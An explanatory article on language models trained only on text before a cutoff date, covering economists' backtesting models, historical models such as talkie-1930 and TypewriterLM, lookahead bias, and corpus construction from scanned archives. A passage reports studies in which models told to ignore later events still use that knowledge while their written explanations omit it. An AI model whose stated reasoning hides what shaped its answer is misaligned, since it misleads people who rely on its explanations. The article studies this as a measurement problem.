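# Language models trained on date-restricted or synthetic text for historical experiments

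## What is a date-restricted language model, and who has built one?

A date-restricted language model is trained only on text written before a chosen cutoff date. A model with a 1913 cutoff has no accounts of the First World War in its training data, so a researcher can ask it about the years after 1913 and compare its answers with what happened. Builders also call these "vintage", "history" or "point-in-time" models, mostly depending on their field. The best-known ones all date from 2024 or later.

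### Where a language model's knowledge comes from

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff. They built its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from their own historical corpus to keep out modern words.

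The rest of the model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Given some text, the program uses the parameters to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a computer repeats this at every position in a huge corpus. After each batch of text, it adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. For a text of tokens x₁ … x_N, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), which is large when the model gives the actual next token a low probability.

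A language model learns facts from its training text because they help it predict that text. If a corpus mentions often enough that the treaty ending the Crimean War was signed in Paris, parameters that encode this fact will predict those passages better, so training adjusts the parameters to encode it. If the corpus stops in 1913, training won't encode the fact that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was shot in Sarajevo in 1914, because no passage mentions it.

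A language model's facts come from its corpus, but how far it can reason from them to something the corpus lacks has to be tested by experiment. Such tests are one of the main reasons for building date-restricted models. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* is therefore premature in concluding that a language model cannot write about scientific breakthroughs that nobody has yet made, except by repeating or combining people's guesses about them.

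Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. One example is TimeCapsuleLLM, which the student Hayk Grigorian trained on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. Given the opening "It was the year of our Lord 1834", it described streets full of "protest and petition" and mentioned the policies of Lord Palmerston, then foreign secretary. Popular Science adds that the model's sample output is not consistently coherent.

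To make a base model respond to instructions, its builders give it post-training, a shorter stage of further training on instructions paired with good responses. If people write these pairs today, or have a modern model write them, the pairs can introduce modern knowledge and language, so the date restriction has to cover this stage too.

Some of the models below are encoders, which instead learn to guess a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. An encoder cannot hold a conversation, but it can turn a passage such as a news headline into a list of numbers for use in a statistical forecast, which is often all an economist needs.

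### Evans's "vintage" models

The AI safety researcher Owain Evans defines a vintage language model as one trained on text, and possibly images, up to a particular date, such as 2019, 1900 or 200 AD. The definition comes from *Vintage Large Language Models*, the transcript of a short talk that treats 2024 as the present. Evans wants enough training data, with very little information from after the chosen date. He thinks it is impossible to exclude all later information, because what survives in an archive depends on what later people chose to keep.

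Evans would choose training data by whether people at the time could have known what it shows, regardless of when the file was made. He would let a Roman-era model train on anatomically accurate pictures of a bee or of an egg cracking, because Romans could see these things for themselves, even though no Roman left such a painting. The models built so far mostly avoid this question by training on text alone. Evans also considers a model trained on everything up to the present, with a date marked on each document so that a user could ask for an answer as of 1900. He does not count it as a true vintage model, because later knowledge may influence its answers about earlier dates.

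Evans's first scientific motive is forecasting. Developers try to improve a language model's forecasts by adding document search, step-by-step reasoning or further training, and they need to know which additions work. Evans proposes a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if their outcomes were still unknown. For example, a model with a 2019 cutoff could forecast the following five years. He is less interested in whether it would have foreseen a pandemic than in how it would have interpreted the early evidence. In the first year of Covid-19, human forecasters were often wrong about the next six months, and a model could be given the same reports in the same order.

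Evans wants to test invention in the same way. He could test whether a model whose training text ends in 1989 can come up with the web or the blockchain, and whether one whose text ends in 1600 can come up with Newton's laws or probability theory. He says the older ideas may be simpler but may have been very hard to reach from what people knew then.

The argument for both proposals concerns training as well as testing. Pretraining rewards a model for imitating text, not for being right. To train a model to forecast well or propose good scientific laws, developers need examples of those tasks done well. People can judge a model's proposals, though this is often hard, and in a game such as Go the rules determine who won. For forecasts and scientific ideas, Evans suggests using history, because the outcomes are already recorded and a model that has not yet seen them can learn from them.

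Evans's humanistic motive is closer to curiosity. Researchers could talk with a simulated person from 1700, famous or ordinary, and find out whether each side understood the other. They could also train a model on Chinese and European texts that no single scholar of the time had read together, and see what follows from the combination. Or they could measure how surprising Shakespeare's plays, or special relativity, are to a model whose corpus ends just before them. In an opinion piece that Popular Science describes, psychologist Michael Varnum and co-authors similarly suggest comparing how simulated Vikings, Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games. Surviving texts over-represent some groups, above all elites, as both Evans and Varnum's group concede, so a model of 1700 can at best represent the people whose writing survived.

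### Economists and their yearly models

Economists came to date-restricted models through a narrower problem, lookahead bias, which means crediting a model with foresight when it may have learned the outcome in training. If a language model reads old news and "predicts" the stock market crash of 2008, nobody can tell whether the prediction came from the news or from accounts of the crash in its training data, as Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DATEDGPT*. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* why finance is especially exposed to this bias. Tests of market efficiency assume that prices reflect only what people knew at the time, and the usual records of asset prices are too short for researchers to test only on recent years, so they have to backtest.

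The economists build families of models, with one cutoff per year, because a backtest over many years needs many models. In the stock-return experiment of Yan and colleagues, each year's model scores the next year's headlines.

Suproteem Sarkar built early date-restricted models in *StoriesLM* (2024). The first family starts with an encoder trained on American newspaper articles from 1900. Each later model is the previous year's model trained further on one more year of articles, up to 1963. A second version has 125 models. StoriesLM's method resembles that of the economists' models, but its cutoffs are as early as those of the historians' models. Drinkall, Rahimikia and two co-authors published TiMaGPT in the same year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes it as twelve small English models trained on news and reconstructed old versions of Wikipedia, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022.

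He and colleagues followed with ChronoBERT, an encoder, and ChronoGPT, which generates text. Each comes in 26 versions, one for every year from 1999 to 2024. Like Sarkar, they train each new version from the previous one. They trained the first ChronoGPT for about three epochs, or full passes, over 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, then added newer text year by year for the later versions. Evans recommends a similar method to save money, in which developers train a model up to one date, keep a copy, and continue training from there.

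Each later model in the chain has also been trained on more text, and from 2013 on ChronoGPT's text includes material from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, which markedly improved the model's predictions. A difference between the 2005 and 2015 models may therefore come from the ten extra years of events or from more and better training. DatedGPT avoids most of this problem but requires a lot of computing. Yan and colleagues train twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens each. One round of pretraining takes about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, a type of AI processor.

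*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* probably describes the largest effort of this kind. Its models have up to 4 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens of dated web text, with a checkpoint for each month from 2013 to 2024.

### Models with cutoffs a century back

Historians, machine-learning researchers and many hobbyists have trained models on older text, usually building one large model rather than a dozen small ones as the economists did. Ranke-4B, which came after TimeCapsuleLLM, is a set of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, built by the economic historians Göttlich, Loibner, Jiang and Voth. In 2026 Venturella released Mr. Chatterbox, trained on British texts from 1837 to 1899. *GPT-1905*, by a developer who publishes as mhla, describes a successor to GPT-1900, an earlier model with a cutoff of 1900. TypewriterLM and talkie-1930 came later.

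Levine, Duvenaud and Radford built talkie-1930 and describe it in *Introducing talkie* (2026). Alec Radford is known for GPT and GPT-2, early models in the series behind ChatGPT. Willison (2026) notes that anyone may use the talkie models under a permissive licence. Anthropic and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving provided money and computing power for the work.

The cutoff date depends on the model's purpose and sometimes on copyright law. Luo and colleagues chose 1913 because it was the last year before the First World War. GPT-1905's corpus ends just before Einstein's 1905 papers, so it includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 because American copyright had expired on everything published up to then.

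A cutoff sets only the latest date for a model's training text. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) notes that talkie-1930's corpus is by no means all from 1930. Similarly, TypewriterLM's corpus runs from 1700 to 1913, with most of its text from the nineteenth century, so anyone who hopes to use it to interview a person of 1913 will get a blend of several generations. TimeCapsuleLLM and Mr. Chatterbox also set an earliest date, which narrows the blend but leaves less text to train on.

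The table lists each model's size and origin. The last column gives the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats, where that figure is known. TypewriterLM, for example, was trained on about 2.6 passes through a corpus of 54 billion tokens. ChronoGPT's parameter count comes from a third party's *ChronoGPT-Instruct (replication)*.

| Model | Builders | Year | Cutoff | Parameters | Training tokens |
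|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoriesLM | Sarkar | 2024 | yearly, 1900–1963 (first family) | 110 million | – |
| ChronoGPT | He and colleagues | 2025 | yearly, 1999–2024 | about 1.55 billion | 21 billion (1999 model); later models add text from a further 65 billion |
| DatedGPT | Yan and colleagues | 2026 | yearly, 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion each |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | Grigorian and Yaghoobian | 2025 | 1875 (text from 1800 on) | 1.22 billion (version 2) | – (90 gigabytes of text) |
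| Ranke-4B | Göttlich and colleagues | 2025 | several, 1913–1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| Mr. Chatterbox | Venturella | 2026 | 1899 (text from 1837 on) | 0.34 billion | – |
| GPT-1900 | mhla | 2026 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion, going by the model's name |
| TypewriterLM | Luo and colleagues | 2026 | 1913 | 7.24 billion | about 140 billion |
| talkie-1930 | Levine and colleagues | 2026 | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

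Nearly all of these models are in English, but some have been built in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* presents Polish models trained on 3.1 billion words from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes similar work in Classical Chinese. A small model can be cheap to build. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Cristi Constantin (2026) describes building a 340-million-parameter model with a 1900 cutoff for about $80.

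Evans imagined a much bigger model. He estimated that a state-of-the-art vintage model might need 50 trillion words and more than $200 million. Modern models do train on that scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), an openly released model, has 975 billion parameters and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens, roughly 170 times as many as talkie-1930. Date-restricted models are correspondingly weak, and most of their failures so far have to be interpreted with that in mind.

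The talkie team planned to close part of the gap quickly. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues wrote that they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough in their view to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. As of early December 2026, neither model seems to have been released. In late May the talkie account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed three models, all with 13 billion parameters: the base model, its conversational version, and a modern twin with the same design and training compute but trained on present-day web text. In mid-September the team's *Introducing talkie* still described the summer release as a hope. In late October Benjamin Breen was still using a 13-billion-parameter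 talkie model for *Who does Talkie say it is?*, in which he altered single neurons to see how the model would then describe itself.

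## Why can a modern model not be told to ignore what it knows?

Instead of building a date-restricted model, a researcher could tell the best modern model that the year is 1990 and ask it what happens next. Economists have tried this and several related shortcuts. Each can let knowledge from after the chosen date into the model's answers, and a researcher can seldom tell which answers it affected.

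### The argument for leaving out the future

A modern model that correctly "predicts" the 2008 crash may be recalling it. Modern models train on text that covers nearly every recorded outcome, so the same doubt applies to almost any backtest.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) state this argument in general form in *The Memorization Problem*. Let θ be the modern model's parameters, and let θₜ be the parameters that the same training procedure would have produced from text up to date t alone. A backtest requires the answer that θₜ would give. Nobody has trained θₜ, so the researcher uses the answer from θ instead, usually adding an instruction such as "use only data before 2010". The instruction changes the model's input but leaves θ as it was. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the answers from θ place no restriction on what θₜ would have answered, whatever instructions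 the researcher tries.

A wrong forecast is no better evidence than a correct one that a model has ignored what it knows about later events. A model that gets economic growth in 2012 wrong may have made a real forecast, or it may have imitated the mistaken forecasts that economists published at the time.

The proof is this general because it assumes nothing about how models behave. Researchers can learn more if they assume that two sets of questions are equally hard. If a model then does much better on the set whose outcomes were in its training data, the difference is an estimate of how much the model gains from later knowledge on average. Researchers still can't correct an individual forecast.

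*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) splits an outcome into two parts, Y = μ + ε, where μ is the best forecast anyone could have made from the information available and ε is the part nobody could have foreseen. A forecasting method has lookahead bias if its forecasts are correlated with ε. Researchers can therefore test for the bias using events whose outcomes were almost entirely unforeseeable.

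Sarkar and Vafa gave Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, biographies of the two leading candidates in each of 732 US House races between 2014 and 2022, and told it to predict the winner using only information from before election day. In very close races, won by between 0.5% and 2%, it named the winner 70–80% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The biographies came from the website Ballotpedia. If its editors had updated them after the vote, the prompt itself could have revealed some winners, so the result may overstate what the model had memorised.

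### The arithmetic of horizons

Testing a model only on events after its cutoff avoids the problem, but for recent models the period since the cutoff is short. A model with a cutoff in January 2026, tested in December 2026, has 11 months of unseen outcomes.

FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how this limits a company that sells forecasts. When its main model had a cutoff in mid-2025, the company could backtest over a few months. Going back a year or more would have required an older generation of models, which were drastically worse. The company forecasts firms' revenues and profit margins to 2030 and 2035, so its backtests cannot check those forecasts at their full length.

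A short period also yields few data points. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had 17 months of data from after their model's cutoff, and a model guessing at random on 17 yes-or-no forecasts can easily score from about 30% to 70%. Researchers often report results from a long period that the model has read about, then add a small later sample as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this check has little value, because a sample that small cannot separate skill from substantial memorisation. Sarkar and Vafa point out that the later months may also happen to be harder or easier to predict than the earlier ones.

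Waiting to see whether a modern model's forecasts come true is impractical when they cover decades. To test a 20-year forecast today, a researcher needs a model with a cutoff of 2006 or earlier. A cutoff at the end of 1930 gives only four complete, non-overlapping 20-year windows: 1931–1950, 1951–1970, 1971–1990 and 1991–2010. Only the first starts right after the cutoff. For the others, the researcher must supply the missing history in the prompt or train more models, with cutoffs in 1950, 1970 and 1990.

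Asking thousands of questions about each window helps less than it seems to, because a model that failed to predict the Second World War would get many questions about the 1940s wrong for that one reason. A cutoff of 1830 would give nine windows instead of four, but from much less text.

Letting the model search the web creates another leak. FutureSearch found that restricting a search engine by date isn't enough, because people update old articles and because the choice of results can reflect later events. Instead, the company saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question before the outcome is known, and its models search only those. Experiments set in 1990 can't use this method, because nobody saved such a collection at the time.

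### What modern models have memorised

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested how much economic history GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with an October 2023 cutoff, could recall. In the basic test, they gave the model only the name of a statistic and a date and asked for the value. They also showed it sets of undated front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked when they had appeared.

| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before its cutoff (from 1990) | After its cutoff |
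|---|---|---|
| Monthly US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Year of the headlines | 98.5% correct | 28.8% correct |
| Exact date of the headlines | 47.0% correct | 7.9% correct |

The sharp drop at the cutoff is good evidence of recall, since nothing else about the task changed there. Recall was better for well-known and recent numbers. For month-end share prices since 1990, the average error was 11% for the largest fifth of companies and 25% for the smallest. For the largest companies since 2014, it was 3%.

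A model that fails a recall test may still have the knowledge. GPT-4o's average error on Apple's share price was 36% when it had only the date, and 6% when it also had the prices of the previous two months. Much of that improvement can be explained without memory, because last month's price is a good guess for this month's. But the model also predicted the direction of the change correctly more often, 84% of the time instead of 73%.

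The problem extends to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues computed embeddings for phrases that named a statistic and a date but left out the value. The embeddings still helped predict inflation and unemployment. A statistical forecast can therefore have lookahead bias even if the economist never asks the model a question and only uses its embeddings as inputs.

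A modern model's knowledge of the past can also be wrong in ways that depend on later information. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly American statistics going back to the Second World War. The model's figures for unemployment and consumer prices were fairly accurate over the whole period, but its figures for economic growth and industrial production missed many of the short-term swings.

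Governments first publish an estimate of economic growth and then revise it, sometimes years later. Whether Crane and colleagues asked for the first estimate or the revised one, the model gave a mixture of the two. A forecaster at the time had only the first estimate, so the model cannot accurately reproduce what that forecaster knew. Crane and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that data from the following quarters influenced the model's figure for a given quarter, even when they told it to ignore later information. For a typical day in the past, there was also a good chance that the model treated at least one major statistic as already published when it wasn't.

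### Telling the model to ignore later events

Sarkar and Vafa tested how well an instruction to ignore later information works. They asked Llama-2 to predict companies' risks for 2020 from 1,000 earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results with investors, held from September to November 2019. The instruction reduced the share of answers that mentioned "COVID-19", a name that did not yet exist at the time of the calls, from 12.2% to 6.8%.

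Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o not to use knowledge from after 2010, then asked whether economic growth exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones. This result, their most striking, comes from the weakest version of the instruction, which appeared only in the system prompt (the standing text that precedes a conversation). When they repeated the instruction in the question itself, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the rest.

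Their test on the S&P 500 is more convincing. For each day, the question included an instruction to use no knowledge from after the day before. The average error was 0.81%, only slightly higher than the 0.61% without the instruction. For days after the model's real training cutoff, the error was about 17%.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of such instructions on ordinary forecasting questions. Li and colleagues gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. 201 of the questions were settled before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and 276 after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. They scored each forecast by the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability given and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and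 always answering 50% scores 0.25.

If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about the same on both sets, but it removed only 48% of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it removed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics, where it removed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. If so, this is a problem for historical experiments, which are mostly about famous events.

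Two checks suggest that the later questions were not simply harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored almost the same on both sets, 0.232 and 0.243. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had a later cutoff, scored better (0.136) than GPT-5.1, which had a cutoff in September 2024 (0.204), but GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen.

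A model's written reasoning doesn't reveal the leak. Li and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Almost 99% of these models' explanations mentioned nothing after the artificial cutoff, yet their gap between the two sets was larger than that of the other models (0.097 against 0.067).

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite. It tested models on questions whose correct answer depends on an artificial cutoff. In one, a model given a 2018 cutoff is asked when the Tokyo Olympics take place. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could know that the pandemic would delay them to 2021. Ordinary models switched to the earlier answer for about 82.5% of direct questions about facts, but for only 19.2% of questions like the Olympics one, where the later event matters without being mentioned. Reasoning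 models switched for 48% to 72% of these questions.

The two results probably measure different abilities. A model can answer "2020" because it knows that the Games were planned for 2020 and then postponed, and can infer which answer the question calls for. It imitates ignorance well by using knowledge it should lack. A forecasting question has no answer from the period for the model to recall, so the model has to choose a probability, and what it knows can shift that probability without appearing in the explanation.

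Better prompting reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had a model restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact with its date before answering. They asked it whether each of 900 historical events, from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first, had ever occurred, with the cutoff set zero to nine years before the event. The success rate was 72.0% with a plain instruction and 89.5% with the new prompt. The correct answer was always "no", so a prompt that only made the model more inclined to say "no" would also have scored well. Even so, the model acknowledged about one in ten of the events, none of which it should have known about.

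### Fake dates

Eliseev and Seleznev, economists at the Bank of Russia, looked for a test that doesn't require judging which events were predictable. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), they give a model the same economic figures twice and change only the dates. One prompt gives the American interest rate, growth and inflation as of May 2005 and asks for the interest rate a year later. The other presents the same figures as if they came from early 2030. Both prompts tell the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except the figures supplied. If the model complied, the change of date would not affect its forecasts, so both prompts should produce the same distribution of forecasts.

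Eliseev and Seleznev ran this test for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each real date and 100 for its fake counterpart. They used three openly available models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to forecast interest rates, inflation and growth. All three models failed the test for every variable, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

The differences were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008 the figures were 0.8% growth, 3.7% inflation and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models mostly treated these as the start of a recession and made lower forecasts, while with the 2030 date they emphasized the risk of inflation more. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations often mentioned no forbidden event and would have looked sound to anyone who hadn't seen the other set.

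Failing this test does not prove that a model used the outcome. The models may have drawn on events between the forbidden date in 2005 and the forecast date in 2008. Using those events breaks the instruction, but a real forecaster in 2008 would have known about them. The models may also react to dates for unrelated reasons. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the future date and found some sensitivity, mostly too small to explain the main result.

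In a second version, they moved the forbidden date up to the forecast date itself, and the models failed again. This time, one answer did show knowledge of the future. Qwen3, forecasting inflation from August 2008, relied partly on the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

The second version is also meant to detect "context bias". When a model forecasts from 2008, it can draw on the policy debates, news reports and other text about 2008 in its training data. It will have no such text when someone uses it to forecast from next year. A backtest can therefore overstate a model's future accuracy even if no outcome leaks in. The same applies to a date-restricted model that forecasts from its own cutoff, unless its users keep supplying it with fresh news.

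Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, propose another diagnostic, which estimates how likely it is that each prompt appeared in a model's training data and then checks whether forecasts are more accurate for prompts with higher estimates. A positive correlation indicates lookahead bias. Such tests can help researchers reject a bad backtest, but passing one doesn't prove that a backtest is sound.

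### Hiding names and dates

If a model can't identify the company or year a text is about, it can't recall what happened next. Researchers therefore mask texts by replacing names, dates and sometimes numbers with neutral labels.

Models are good at identifying companies from masked text. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings calls, and GPT-4 identified 70% of the companies. When they also removed product names, it identified 61%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked names, numbers, places and dates. GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and placed 93% of Apple's calls in the correct quarter and year. Among the smallest third of companies, it identified 31%.

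Masking hides a company's identity better when the text is short. Given a single masked headline about one of the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for always guessing the company with the most headlines. But a text with that much removed may no longer support a useful forecast. As Sarkar and Vafa note, "slow and steady" means different things for a manufacturer and a technology company.

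Masking identifying details is hardly possible for history on a larger scale. A question about whether the great powers of Europe will go to war within five years has to describe the powers, their alliances and their armaments, and any description detailed enough to reason from would also reveal that the year is 1913.

### Removing the knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning methods are meant to change what a model can draw on. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) proposes an alternative to retraining a leading model for each backtest, which it considers too expensive. The method uses two small models, one further trained on material to forget, such as events after 2010, and the other on material to keep. As the large model writes, the small ones adjust its scores for each possible next token to steer it away from the material to forget.

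*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) describes FINCAD, a method that also works while the model is generating text. It first searches for a prompt that brings out what the model has memorized about the market, then reduces the influence of that material on the forecast. The strength of the correction depends on how confidently the model seems to recall a given company and date. In tests of five fairly small models on the shares of five large companies, FINCAD cut one model's average simulated returns by 67% for the years covered by its training data. The three larger models' returns hardly changed for 2025, which their training data did not cover.

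This is encouraging, because a method that simply damaged the models should have hurt the 2025 results as well. But it doesn't show that all the memorised outcomes are gone. Lopez-Lira and colleagues extend their proof to models that have been further trained to forget. Nobody can tell from the outputs alone whether a model has lost the information or learned not to show it. Finding out would require examining the model's parameters.

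Unlearning becomes harder as the period to be removed gets longer. A developer can remove five years of share prices by suppressing a narrow set of facts, but turning a modern model into one of 1913 would require removing most of what it learned, including the later science, vocabulary and moral attitudes that run through nearly all its training text. Training a new model on old text is then more direct.

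### Putting a date on every document

One problem with prompted cutoffs may be that much training text has no date. Crane and colleagues give this as a reason why models mix up first estimates and revisions. Evans's proposed "compartmentalised model", a single model trained on dated documents, would address this directly.

The labels would probably prevent many obvious anachronisms, since documents from 1900 don't mention television. But the model would use the same parameters for every date, and nothing in the training would penalise it for using later knowledge to predict an earlier document. If accounts of the First World War make it better at predicting which quarrels filled the newspapers of 1912, training will strengthen that connection. A user who then asked for a forecast as of 1912 couldn't rule out that knowledge of the war had influenced the answer, which is the contamination Evans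 has in mind. He suggests such a model as a complement to true date-restricted models, which could delegate some tasks to it.

### Lookback bias

Excluding later text does not prevent a problem in the other direction, which Kakhbod and Li (2025), in *NoLBERT*, call lookback bias. A model trained on text from a long period can blur the meanings a word had at different times. In the early 1900s "running a program" meant organising an event, and by the end of the century it usually meant executing computer code. A model trained on the whole century may represent the phrase as something in between, and so misread texts from either end. TypewriterLM is trained on two centuries of text, so it is exposed to this bias even if no later text has leaked in.

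Kakhbod and Li trained NoLBERT, an encoder with 109 million parameters, only on text from 1976 to 1995. Like TimeCapsuleLLM, it has an earliest date for its training text as well as a latest one. The corpus includes film scripts, novels, parliamentary debates, patents and academic papers.

To check the result, they chose 20 words whose meaning had changed between the training period and the 2020s, and had GPT-5 write a pair of sentences for each. For "token", one sentence was about a token of gratitude and the other about a cryptocurrency token. They hid the word and measured the probability NoLBERT gave it in each sentence. On average, the word was about 16 times as probable in the older sense as in the newer one. With 20 other words, the word was about 13 times as probable in its 1976–1995 sense as in its nineteenth-century one.

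These tests show that the model favours the meanings of its own period, though 40 words are a small sample. Some of the difference may also come from other words in the sentence. The cryptocurrency example contains "DAO", a kind of online organisation, and an unfamiliar term can make any nearby word harder to guess.

Kakhbod and Li would use a date-restricted model such as NoLBERT when the answer goes beyond the text, as in predicting how a share price will react to an earnings call. They think a large modern model may be better for summarising a document or classifying it by precise guidelines, because the answer is in the text.

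Lopez-Lira and colleagues draw the line more strictly, by asking whether an analyst would answer differently after learning what happened next. That knowledge wouldn't change a word count or a list of extracted names, but it can change a judgment of tone. An article from 2007 about rising house prices may have seemed optimistic at the time, and a model that has read about the crash of 2008 may label it negative. Precise guidelines about which statements count as optimistic would reduce that risk, but a researcher who wants to know how the article read in 2007 needs a model whose training text ends that year.

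## How is a date-restricted training corpus built, and how does later knowledge get into it?

Training on old text keeps later knowledge out of a model only if the text really is old. Builders mostly use books and newspapers that libraries have scanned. They depend on library catalogues for dates and on software for transcriptions, and errors in either can let in later knowledge. A corpus of several hundred thousand volumes is too large to check by reading.

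### How much old text there is

Two of the largest English models, TypewriterLM and talkie-1930, draw on Institutional Books, a collection from Harvard Library that Google began scanning in 2006. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the text of 983,004 volumes they identified as free of copyright, a total of 242 billion tokens.

A builder can use only part of Institutional Books. English makes up about 44% of the text, followed by German (17%) and French (14%). For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues kept English books dated up to 1913 whose transcriptions had a quality score above 92 (the collection's average is about 88). They also dropped paragraphs shorter than 100 characters to remove fragments. These filters left about 53 billion tokens. They added smaller collections for variety, including 915 million tokens of British Library books, 193 million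 of parliamentary debates and 39 million of trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Institutional Books still supplies 97.7% of their corpus.

Newspapers may hold more text than books, but less of it is ready for use. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) extracted 16.3 billion tokens from 1,473,635 scans of newspapers published between 1795 and 1930 and held at Boston Public Library. At that rate, about 11,000 tokens per scan, 22 million scans would yield as much text as all of Institutional Books. The project eventually aims to process tens of millions of scans.

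The talkie corpus also includes periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Levine and colleagues say their collection contains hundreds of billions of English tokens, but they don't break this down by type. Patents and court decisions are easy to filter by date because each normally carries an official one.

Other languages have much less text. For the Polish corpus in *Wieszcz-XIX*, Szymon Kocur searched the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, for Polish items from 1800 to 1918. The search returned about 358,000 items, which Kocur treats as an upper limit for the corpus. The corpus currently has about 6.7 billion tokens.

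### Why English corpora often stop at 1930

In the United States, a work published or registered before 1978 generally stays in copyright for 95 years. Katten's *As the calendar turned its page new works entered the public domain* explains that the copyright ends on 1 January of the 96th year. Works from 1930 therefore became free to copy on 1 January 2026. *Lifecycle of Copyright* (Tucker, 2025) lists films, music and books among them.

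Talkie's cutoff follows from this rule. The limit moves forward by a year every January, so publications from 1931 will become available on 1 January 2027.

The copyright cutoff year has no special meaning for an experiment. It limits which texts builders can freely collect and publish, though a model could also learn from later text, and Ranke-4B has cutoffs as late as 1946. But a researcher who wants to test 20-year forecasts from 1950 or 1970 will find much less text that is free to use.

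### What the surviving text leaves out

About 61% of the Harvard collection's catalogue records are dated between 1820 and 1920, and 37% between 1880 and 1910 alone. A model trained on the collection therefore learns from far more text from the late nineteenth century than from the eighteenth.

The collection also reflects what a university library bought. Cargnelutti and colleagues used a classifier to sort the volumes by topic, and it labelled 24% as language and literature, 13% as law, 12% as philosophy, psychology or religion, and 1.7% as technology. Luo and colleagues describe their corpus as centred on the United States and Britain, with no records from other English-speaking regions.

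Some gaps have more mundane causes. The best Polish newspapers of the period are in Polona, the digital collection of Poland's national library. When Kocur was collecting text in the summer of 2026, Polona's server refused requests for transcriptions, so the corpus has none of them. The transcriptions are now available without a login.

Evans's point that an archive depends on what later people chose to keep also applies to scanning. Financial researchers call a similar problem survivorship bias. Anyone who studies past prices only for companies in today's S&P 500 will conclude that companies nearly always do well, because the failures are missing. Similarly, if libraries were more likely to keep and scan the work of scientists whose theories later succeeded, those theories would appear more often in a model's training data than in what people read at the time. The model could then seem far-sighted,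 and no date filter could correct this, because every document predates the cutoff.

Cleaning can leave out even more. Kocur's software dropped longer lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic, because most such lines are badly transcribed. This removed about 12% of the text by size but 52% of the digits, since price lists and tables also consist largely of numbers. A model trained on the remaining text learns from relatively few of the figures that an economic forecaster of the period would have used.

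### From scan to text

There was no digital publishing in 1930, so every text from that period has to be transcribed from paper, usually by optical character recognition (OCR) software. Conventional OCR programs do poorly on anything but simple layouts and clean scans. In talkie's version of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, "lovely emerald green" appears as "l^^ely e^merald ^reen".

Errors like these make training less efficient. A model's vocabulary may have a single token for "emerald", but the tokenizer has to split "e^merald" into several fragments. Part of the training then goes to predicting noise, and the model gets fewer examples of the real word.

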